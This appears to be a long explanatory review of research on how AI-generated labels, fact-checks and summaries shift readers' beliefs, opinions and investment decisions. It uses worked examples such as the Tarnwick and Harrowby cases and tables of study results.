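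Two designs improved readers' F1 score, which measures how closely their choices matched those of expert annotators. One highlighted biased phrases in the text, and the other was a gauge that showed the share of biased words on a scale divided into low, medium and high. Both raised F1 by about 0.07 after statistical adjustment, from an average of 0.43 in the group without help. People who had seen highlights found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the group without help, and their precision was slightly higher (82% versus 77%).

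A plain bar showing the same percentage as the gauge had no detectable effect on this test, and it made people perceive less bias in the statements. This is probably because the researchers classed anything above 30% biased words as "high bias", but a bar that is one-third full looks low. The credibility score, shown as a row of shields, and the left-to-right scale for the source did not significantly improve detection either. With only around 30 people per design, the study could easily have missed small benefits.

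Readers' own politics often mattered more than the design. People were worse at finding biased words in statements they agreed with.

Human experts chose the highlights, and they did not always agree about which words were biased. If an AI marked the wrong words, readers might learn the wrong lesson just as well. But highlights have an advantage over a bare score because readers can see which words were marked and decide whether they agree. Highlighting "every" in the Tarnwick post would show readers which word makes it false.

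### Posts without a label

Labels can also change what readers believe about unlabeled posts. If a feed marks some posts "false", readers may conclude that the unmarked ones passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. In an experiment with 5,271 people, they found that warnings slightly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them and raised belief in false headlines without them.

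Some of this is correct reasoning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts are false, and a labeler flags half of the false ones and no true ones. Of the 800 posts without a flag, 200 are false. The chance that an unflagged post is false has dropped from 40% to 25%, so readers should trust it more. In general, if b is the base rate of false posts, r is recall and f is the false-flag rate,

P(false | no flag) = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

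The inference is mistaken when readers overestimate how much the labeler checks. If the labeler flags only 5% of the false posts, 380 of the 980 unflagged posts are false, or 39%. A missing flag is then almost no evidence that a post is true, but readers can't see what share of false posts the labeler catches, and may assume that unflagged posts are accurate. This is a serious concern for Community Notes, since very few of the posts that readers question get a public note.

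Studies of provenance labels have found similar side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But participants became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more skeptical of true claims with labeled AI images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists several other studies in which AI labels lowered belief in true claims or raised belief in unlabeled misleading content. These results support the idea that readers draw conclusions from missing labels, but they don't show how large the effect is for AI verdicts on text.

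An experiment that measures only labeled headlines can't show whether labels increase belief in unlabeled falsehoods. The ChatGPT experiment has this limitation because every headline in its labeled condition came with a fact-check. Most posts on X carry no label, so a small increase in belief in unlabeled falsehoods there could outweigh a large fall in belief in the few labeled ones. One remedy is to show which posts a labeler has checked and found accurate, so that readers would have less reason to take a missing label as approval.

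### From surveys to real feeds

Survey participants miss some labels, even though they pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants who saw warnings remembered seeing some, but they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) found that some people did not notice the warnings and others remembered warnings they had never seen.

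Many AI labels appear only when someone asks for them. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, 52% opened most of them (an average of 37 out of 40), while the rest opened an average of 7.5. Those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused this difference, because people may have clicked on headlines they already found convincing, and the experiment could not separate that from the effect of reading the fact-check.

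Single-session studies also provide little evidence about how readers respond after weeks of labels. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news helped briefly, but partisan bias later returned. The study used only three fake stories, so it can't show how quickly warnings usually wear off.

Repetition makes false claims more believable. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that people rated false headlines they had seen before as 4.4% more accurate than new ones in India and 7.0% more accurate in the Philippines. Someone who sees the Tarnwick claim five times, only once with a label, might believe it more than someone who never saw it. Readers who see labels repeatedly could also learn which labelers to trust, but one-session experiments rarely last long enough to measure this.

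People risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would share a post, so researchers also look at behaviour on real platforms. Slaughter et al. and Chuai et al. both studied reposts on X after a Community Note appeared, and found that notes slow the spread of misleading posts.

Such an effect is hard to measure because nobody assigns notes at random. Most posts spread quickly at first and then fade, so reposts would fall after a note appeared even if the note had no effect. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the note, typically from similar posts that had none at that point. The estimate will be wrong if the posts with notes were already fading faster, for example because people had lost interest in the news or other users had debunked the posts in the replies.

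A note can reduce only the reposts that come after it appears. Suppose a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, 8,000 of them in the first day. A note that appears after a day and halves later reposts would prevent 1,000, or 10% of the total. If the same note appeared after an hour, when the post had 1,000 reposts, it would prevent 4,500. The median helpful note in the Grok data from early 2025 took 21 hours to appear, so AI writers could help considerably by being faster, even if their notes were no more persuasive than volunteers' notes.

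*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study that found warning labels on Twitter had no overall effect on how users interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. This matches the survey evidence that specific information works better than a bare label.

The largest randomised trials in the field have tested reminders to think about accuracy rather than evaluative labels. Glauser describes one on Facebook with 33 million users, in which adverts carrying these reminders reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among people who had shared misinformation before. The trial followed people for only an hour after they saw an advert. A similar trial on Twitter with over 157,000 users found reductions of up to 6.3%. A label on a specific false post is more informative than a general reminder and might work better, but these figures are a reason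 not to assume that a 25% effect in a survey will be as large on a real platform.

A trial of AI verdicts could work the same way. A platform could prepare labels for a large set of posts, randomly withhold them from some users, and compare what the two groups shared over several months. It would also need to count shares of unlabeled posts, to capture any implied truth effect. Withholding warnings about dangerous claims would be hard to justify. But for posts near the labeler's threshold, where the operator is unsure whether a label helps, choosing at random would be no worse than guessing, as the operator does now.

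## How do AI summaries change readers' opinions?

An accurate summary can still favour one side through omission, order, emphasis and tone, as the two Tarnwick summaries do. Suppose a local newspaper prints this report: "Harrowby closed its main street to cars for six months. Shops on the street sold 4% less than in the same months last year. Road injuries in the town centre fell from 14 to 6. The council will vote in May on whether to make the closure permanent."

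| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| "Road injuries in central Harrowby fell by more than half after the town closed its main street to cars. The council will vote on making the closure permanent." | "Harrowby shops lost sales during a six-month ban on cars in the main street. The council may now make the ban permanent." |

Each summary opens with the best fact for its side and omits the best fact for the other, so readers have a reason to support or oppose the closure by the time they reach the vote. "More than half" sounds more impressive than "eight fewer injuries", and "lost sales" doesn't show how small the loss was. "Ban" sounds harsher than "closure". Both summaries suggest that the closure caused the change, which the report doesn't establish.

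A summary that leaves out a qualification can make a result sound more certain than it is. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a test of almost 5,000 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific papers. Up to 73% of the summaries gave inaccurate conclusions.

The order in which a model receives several articles can also affect its summary of them. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article for, one against and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a "neutral overview" of each set for each of the six possible orders. The overviews tended to be closest in meaning to whichever article came first. A search engine's ranking could therefore slant a summary even if the model had no political preference.

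### How often a summary changes the tone of its source

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change a text's tone when they summarise it. The texts were 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini labelled each text and each summary positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original text's.

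The researchers also measured whether summaries favoured a text's opening. They split each text into three equal parts and scored how similar in meaning each part was to the summary, with 1 meaning identical. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its similarity to the first part was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle part.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Favoured opening, reviews | Favoured opening, interviews |
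|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

On average, the label changed in 26.4% of cases and the summary favoured the opening in 10.1%. All six models are now old, and most are small. But the two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the tone of interviews most often, so later models may still have the problem.

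Most of the changes in sentiment were mild. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks them down for the first four models. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, and most changes in interviews were between neutral and negative. Summaries switched between positive and negative in at most 0.8% of interviews and 4.0% of reviews. Telling one model not to alter the sentiment made almost no difference.

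The rates also include an unknown number of labelling errors. If GPT-4o mini mislabelled a random 10% of texts and 10% of summaries, more than 18% of the pairs would have different labels even if no summary had changed the tone. The share would be lower if it tended to make the same mistake on a text and its summary. Many texts are also mixed in tone, so any single label for them is partly arbitrary. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps and price, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review "neutral" and GPT-3.5's summary of it "negative", which counts as a change in framing. But returning a tablet is a negative verdict on it, so the summary may have conveyed the reviewer's opinion more clearly than the review's label did.

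The measure of how much summaries favour the opening is weaker still. As one fix, the researchers summarised each third of a review separately, at equal length. The share of summaries that favoured the opening should have fallen, but it rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. This suggests that the measure picks up something besides neglect of the later parts, perhaps that people name the product and the main point at the start. The editor handling Alessa and colleagues' paper also rejected their assumption that all parts of an interview are equally valid, writing in the peer reviews, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

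UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms, though the university and the paper both describe it as "32% more likely".

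The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, so the result is close to a worst case. In the earlier data, about 2% of review summaries changed the framing from negative to positive. If only those summaries affected purchases, the average effect across all summaries would be about 0.6 points.

Another problem for real shoppers is that some of the reviews going into a summary are fake. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Sellers who manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries. The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, but they got the same result with several methods of inference.

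### Summaries above search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated health issues. Some saw no AI summary, and the others saw one that emphasised either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of each kind of summary compared with no summary.

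| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The paper's abstract reports that summaries shifted all three outcomes, but summaries of benefits clearly shifted only the first. Summaries of harms may have a stronger effect, though the differences between the two kinds could be due to chance.

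Attitudes shifted by another 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms when the summary was at the top of the page instead of the middle. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. If the groups were about equal in size, these figures imply that a summary in the middle changed attitudes between half and two-thirds as much as one at the top.

Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI more. Summaries of harms also had more effect on these people's intentions and policy support, but changed attitudes by about the same amount regardless of trust, so distrusting AI only partly protects readers from being influenced. Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, who are probably the most likely to search for it.

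The researchers deliberately slanted each summary, while a real AI Overview might mention both benefits and harms. Their experiment measures how far a slanted summary can shift opinions, but not how slanted real summaries are. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of an extra paragraph on the page, because no group saw the same text attributed to a human author.

### Accurate histories with a political lean

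A summary that a model wasn't asked to slant is a better test of everyday use. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four kinds of historical summary. One came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote default, liberal and conservative versions, all factually accurate.

Every participant read about two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

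| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary has a small effect. A rise of 0.1 points is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step to the left while the rest don't move. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if both had the same effect. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but all four averages lie between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4).

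The evidence for the default summary's effect is also fragile. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the summary had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The evidence for the liberal summary's effect is stronger, because that summary moved all three groups to the left by about 0.2 points. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives. GPT-4o may have written less convincingly against its own political lean, or readers may have resisted conservative arguments more than liberal ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

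Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and two events can't represent history, let alone all the topics people look up. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to use a liberal framing by default for similar events, including other labour protests and race riots, but they did not test whether those summaries changed readers' opinions.

### Which baseline should count as unslanted?

The default AI summary left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's version did, but this doesn't establish that the AI summary was slanted. Wikipedia's version may have leaned to the right, or the AI summary may have included a relevant fact that Wikipedia left out. Deciding which text was slanted requires a text or an average to treat as unslanted.

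One possible neutral baseline is the midpoint between the averages for the two deliberately slanted summaries, about 3.52. The default summary's average is about 0.05 points to the left of that and Wikipedia's is about 0.05 to the right, so by this measure the two are almost equally slanted, in opposite directions. The midpoint isn't necessarily neutral either, because the liberal version may have been more extreme or better written than the conservative one. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

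| Baseline | What a difference from it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | The whole effect of reading the summary | A fair summary can also change opinions |
| The full source | What the model changed by summarising | The source may be slanted |
| Wikipedia | Departure from a text that anyone can edit | Its editors may share a slant |
| A summary that both sides approve | Departure from what opponents can accept | Both sides may prefer to omit an awkward fact |

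The full source is the best baseline for judging the summariser. If the Harrowby report were unfair to shopkeepers, an accurate summary of it would be too, but the newspaper would be to blame. A search engine is more responsible for any unfairness in its summaries, because it chooses its sources as well as summarising them. Its summaries need a baseline outside those sources, such as Wikipedia or a text that both sides approve.

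Wikipedia is a sensible baseline for an experiment because people who disagree can edit the same article. But its quality varies, and an article about a 1919 strike may have had few editors with opposing views. Using several baselines would be safer. If a summary left its readers more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, of the full sources and of a text approved by both sides, it would be much harder to defend than if its readers differed only from the Wikipedia readers.

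Researchers could also find out which sentences shift readers' opinions. They could replace one sentence of the AI's summary at a time with Wikipedia's version of the same point and test each result on new readers. If most of the shift came from a loaded adjective, the summary would be slanted by almost anyone's standard. If it came from an accurate death toll that Wikipedia's summary omitted, it might be better to add the toll to Wikipedia's summary.

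### Summaries of other people's opinions

On social media, AI systems also summarise what other users think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of summary on 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. One was a written summary of the main arguments, and the other showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

The percentages made participants conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Following a majority can be reasonable if its members are well informed, but commenters are rarely a random sample of the public. If 80 of 100 commenters oppose Harrowby's car ban, they may be the people who were angry enough to write. "80% disagree" would describe the thread accurately, but readers could easily think it means that 80% of the town opposes the ban.

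The written summaries, by contrast, made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. For example, "Some residents welcome the closure, while others worry about trade" would fit a thread with a 50–50 split or a 95–5 split. Whether the smaller change in opinion was good depends on the comments. A written summary could protect readers from a misinformed crowd, but it could also hide that nearly everyone with relevant experience agrees.

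Summaries also affect what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries of discussions led to better comments without consistently making them more toxic. However, people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more similar in meaning to the summary. A summary's slant could therefore spread through comments to people who never read the summary. The Oxford Internet Institute reports on research into how such influence could steer the opinion of a whole network.

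### Do readers notice the slant?

Readers who haven't seen the source can hardly notice what a summary omits. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers perceive changes in tone and framing. AI models rewrote a news article about FEMA, the US disaster agency, in four versions that combined a neutral or highly emotional tone with balanced or one-sided framing. Each version had 45 readers, and another 45 read the original.

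| Version | Perceived bias, 1 to 7 | Trustworthiness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Readers did not reliably rate the one-sided versions as more biased or less trustworthy, even though the models had removed or played down opposing views. Both emotional versions raised average disgust from 2.62 out of 5 for the original to 3.36, and the emotional, one-sided version raised average anxiety from 2.84 to 3.53. A calm summary that leaves out one side may therefore make readers less suspicious than an emotional one that includes both.

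The study is weak evidence for this, because it used only one article and small groups. Participants gave the original fairly high scores for both bias and trustworthiness, which suggests that some chose high numbers without much thought. The researchers also discarded about half of the written answers as too poor to use, including some that were clearly AI-generated.

According to the paper's abstract, telling readers about the AI's involvement modestly improved trustworthiness, but in its results average trust fell by about 0.26 points after the disclosure. Participants also read the original article before giving their second ratings, so the fall may have come from seeing what the AI had changed. If so, following a link to the original article would help readers more than a notice that AI wrote the summary.

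### How many readers stop at the summary?

*Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Many people don't follow the links in those results.

UCLA Anderson Review cites data in which people ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with an AI summary and 16% of searches without one. The summaries may have kept people from reading further, but Google may also show them more often for simple questions, which need no further reading.

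Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with a field experiment. They recruited people to install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks and, for a randomly chosen group, removed Google's AI Overviews. The sample was 1,065 people using Chrome on a computer, according to PPC Land, so the results may not hold for phones.

The researchers report in ProMarket that clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. Searches that ended without a click on any link rose by 34.5% in relative terms, so if 40 of 100 searches would have ended that way without Overviews, about 54 would with them. The Overviews did not change how often people searched or clicked on adverts, and they did not improve people's experience of searching.

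People who search without clicking a link haven't always accepted the summary's framing. They may have wanted a phone number or ignored the summary. But many people who use AI for news read only the summary. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that they seem to prefer AI answers to individual stories even though they know the answers are imperfect. They may be less aware of what the answers leave out.

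### Do small shifts matter?

GPT-4o's default summary shifted opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in one person but could matter in a close vote. If opinions on a policy follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, that shift would raise support from 50% to about 56%. This assumes every voter reads the summary and keeps the new opinion until the vote. If only a tenth of the 60% who read AI summaries saw one on the issue, support would rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

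The real effect could be smaller, because opinions may drift back after a single reading, and people also hear about important issues from friends, campaigns and the news. But someone who searches for an issue many times may see the same slant each time.

The effect of AI summaries also depends on what people would have read instead. Newspapers and websites are often more slanted than a default AI summary, so replacing them with summaries could make some readers' information more balanced. But different outlets slant in different directions. If 100 equally popular outlets each moved their readers by 0.1 points in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out, and average opinion would typically move by only about 0.01 points. If everyone instead read summaries from one model that moved readers by 0.1 points in the same direction, average opinion would move by the full 0.1 points.

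## What do AI labels and summaries do to investors?

A "bullish" tag on financial news can mean that the text sounds positive, that the share price will rise, or that investors should buy. Suppose a headline reads, "Tarnwick's profit climbs 20% to a record," but investors had expected 30%. The headline sounds positive, but the shares will probably open at about $45, down from $50. An analyst who thinks they are worth $45 would then see no reason to buy or sell.

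| What the tag claims | Correct tag | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The text sounds positive or negative | Bullish | Ask readers to rate the wording |
| The price will rise or fall | Bearish | Look at the price after a stated period |
| Investors should buy or sell | Neutral | Compare the likely return and risk with what the investor needs |

A customer who sees only the word "bullish" can't tell whether it describes the tone of a text or forecasts the share price. Someone who mistook tone for a forecast might buy Tarnwick shares just before they fell. Researchers also use "sentiment" for both tone and trading decisions, so a good result in one study may not apply to another.

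### Which companies do models favour?

A company's name can change a model's rating of the same sentence. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) describes a test in which a model rates a sentence about financial results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. The bias is the score with the name minus the score without it, so a sentence that gets 4 with the name and 3 without has a bias of +1. The name shouldn't affect a tag that describes tone, but it may be useful for a tag that forecasts the price, because the model can use it to infer what investors were expecting.

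Hiding a company's name doesn't fully prevent a model from recognizing it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) removed names, dates and price moves from news about large US companies. Commercial models still picked the right company from four candidates 62% to 74% of the time. Guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets would have been right 28% of the time.

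*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on financial misinformation and found that their verdicts also depended on where the scenario was set. Scenarios in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region generally shifted verdicts in a negative direction, while US scenarios mostly shifted them in a positive one. The verdicts of larger and more advanced models shifted less.

Some models also favour certain kinds of stock. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US stocks. Each argument predicted a rise or fall of 5%, so the text favoured neither decision. Each model made ten decisions per stock. Its preference score for each stock was the gap between its number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25,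 because ten random choices seldom split evenly.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 on energy companies but 0.75 on makers of everyday consumer goods. The scores ignore whether a model leaned toward buying or selling, so DeepSeek-V3 could have scored 0.86 by almost always buying large companies or by almost always selling them. They therefore can't show that most of the models prefer large companies, as Lee and colleagues conclude. They show only that DeepSeek-V3 made more consistent decisions about large companies than about small ones, perhaps because its training data contained more about the large ones.

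In another test, on investment style, one side argued that a stock's recent trend would continue and the other that it would reverse. All six models sided with the reversal more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Models often kept to these leanings despite stronger opposing evidence. When the opposing arguments predicted a 15% move and the favoured ones only 5%, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time. A model like this might call a falling stock "bullish" partly because it tends to expect a rebound.

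A labeler can also copy an opinion from the text it reads. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports that each stated a rating in the first sentence. Models gave their own ratings after reading the original report, the report without that sentence, or the report with a false rating in its place.

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time without the rating and 95% with it. When the rating was false, GPT-5 tagged the report with it 34% of the time. Some of these tags may have been its own opinion, but it had disagreed with the analyst on only 13% of reports when it saw no rating. The false rating, one sentence in a report thousands of words long, therefore accounts for at least 21 percentage points of that 34%. Other models gave the false rating between 11% and 60% of the time.

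Copying the analysts wouldn't help investors much either. They rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish. Based on later returns, Hu and Zhao classified 30% of the stocks as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and most models did about as well when they could see the analysts' ratings. Deleting every sentence with strongly opinionated words helped most models, but the best still reached only 38%. The researchers point out that some models beat the analysts, but the analysts did worse than a labeler that always answered "neutral", which would have been right 40% of the time.

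### What financial summaries leave out

Many investors would rather read a summary than a company's quarterly filing. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary leads to the same decision as the full document. The study used sections of 300 filings and transcripts of 297 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each document in about 4% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then classified the company's outlook as bullish, neutral or bearish. No people made decisions, so the results may not apply to human investors.

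| What the deciding models read | Decision changed, filings | Decision changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |

The models sometimes changed their decision after rereading the same filing. After accounting for this, summarising increased the rate of changes by about 24 percentage points rather than 31.5.

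Summaries of filings tended to keep headline results and drop the facts needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. For example, "Tarnwick's sales rose 12%, mainly because one retailer placed its spring order early" might become "Tarnwick's sales rose 12%." The shorter sentence is true, but it makes the growth look more likely to last. When the researchers added missing context to summaries that had changed the decision, 37% of the decisions on filings changed back, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

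A summary can change an investor's decision without making it worse, because the full document can also mislead. The researchers therefore tested summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Forecasts from ordinary summaries had a correlation with actual returns about an eighth lower than forecasts from full documents. When an AI agent compared summaries from different models with the source and chose the best-supported one, the correlation was 8% higher than with full documents. Without knowing the correlations themselves, it is hard to tell whether these differences would affect an investor's profits.

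*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested only three human investors, along with three AI models. They chose stocks to trade using only a digest of market news, written by either journalists or GPT-4o. They used morning digests to predict prices at that day's close and evening digests to predict prices at the next day's open. The table shows how often their predictions were right. The figures for AI digests are averages of two versions that selected stocks in different ways.

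| Who traded | Morning digest by journalists | Morning digest by AI | Evening digest by journalists | Evening digest by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 46% | 47% | 56% |
| AI models | 42% | 45% | 62% | 57% |

People did better with the AI digests, while the models did better with the journalists' evening digests. But one person's 75% accuracy with one version of the AI evening digest raised people's average for AI evening digests from 53% to 56%. With so few participants, the experiment can't show which kind of digest is better for investors in general.

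The digests may also have affected people's trades. Participants chose to sell an average of 1.36 stocks after reading a journalist's morning digest, but only 0.56 or 0.96 after reading an AI version. Huang and colleagues suggest that the AI text may emphasise good news. That could cost investors money in a falling market, when they need to notice reasons to sell.

### How closely do people follow AI advice?

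In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI recommendations on 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions. In spring 2024, participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choices. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

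The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two recommendations. The one from GPT-4 Turbo had 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the one from GPT-4o had 20%. People who saw the riskier recommendation ended up with about 14 percentage points more in those products than people who saw the safer one. Across the whole portfolio, 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final choices (95% confidence interval, 30% to 43%).

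After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of people changed their portfolio. Of these, 95% moved toward the advice, on average about halfway. The riskier recommendation raised both expected returns and risk, but had no detectable effect on expected return per unit of risk. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen better without it.

Half of the participants also saw a short rationale. With a rationale, 41% of the difference reached final portfolios, compared with 32% without one, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +22 percentage points, so rationales could have no effect or a large one. Wang and colleagues found that detailed explanations of political labels were more persuasive than short ones, so longer rationales might also influence investors more.

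The recommendations depended partly on chance. The researchers gave each model the same prompt 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. A customer who asked either model once would usually have received a different portfolio from the one the researchers used.

Studies of robo-advisers, automated services that recommend or manage investments, provide some evidence from real accounts. Choi and colleagues cite one study in which robo-advice in employee savings plans increased investors' attention and trading, and another in which robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns. But a specialised service that manages a portfolio may influence investors much more than a label or short summary does.

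A brokerage could measure the effect of its digests by randomly withholding them from some customers, just as a social media platform could withhold verdicts from some users. Comparing stocks with and without digests would be misleading, because Robinhood favours widely viewed stocks for digests, and customers would probably trade those more anyway.

### Checking tags against prices

Forecasts about shares are easier to score than most labels because market prices show an outcome every day. But a forecast can only be scored if it has a time limit and a benchmark. An auditor could use prices to check whether shares rated "70% likely to beat the S&P 500 over the next five trading days" did so about 70% of the time. "Bullish" alone is too vague to check, since almost any share will rise at some point.

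Testing a model on old news is unreliable because it may have learned from its training data what happened next. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 27% acknowledged this kind of problem. Just 1% mentioned survivorship bias, which makes investing look safer than it is by leaving out companies that failed. Tests can also make a strategy look profitable by ignoring trading costs.

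Dehkordi and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in a test that covered January to July 2026 and was published in November 2026. They decided on their main analysis before looking at the test results and hid the companies' identities as far as they could. Three commercial AI models read news about S&P 500 companies at 9:15 a.m., fifteen minutes before the market opened, and forecast how each share would perform over the next five trading days relative to the market and its sector.

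The researchers scored the forecasts with the information coefficient. Each day, they ranked the companies by forecast and by actual price move, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The coefficient is the average of these daily correlations. A coefficient of 1 means the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 means they had no relationship.

The commercial models scored 0.074 to 0.077 on price moves between the previous day's close and the morning's open. If forecasts and price moves follow bell curves, a model with that score would pick the better of two stocks between 52% and 53% of the time. The scores were about zero for moves after the open. The models had some success telling good news from bad, but the price already reflected the news by the time an investor could buy at the open. Part of the overnight move had happened before the models read the news, so their overnight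 scores probably overstate how well they could forecast it.

A customer who sees an accurate "bullish" tag at noon may be learning why the price rose that morning rather than what it will do next. The models were badly overconfident, with expected calibration errors between 0.21 and 0.36. No planned trading strategy remained convincing after the researchers subtracted costs and adjusted for how many strategies they had tried.

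The news supplier's own sentiment tags scored 0.047 for the move from one day's close to the next, slightly better than the commercial models' 0.039 to 0.044. The supplier produced the tags after the fact, so they may include hindsight. Even with that possible advantage, a strategy that used them to trade from the open to the close lost money after costs.

Early success was a poor guide to later results. A model the researchers trained themselves scored 0.065 for the whole day's move in late 2025, but only 0.020 in the 2026 test. An app that advertises a few good months may also do worse later. Share prices of smaller companies may react to news more slowly than those in the S&P 500, which would give a good forecast more to predict.

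### When a label moves the price

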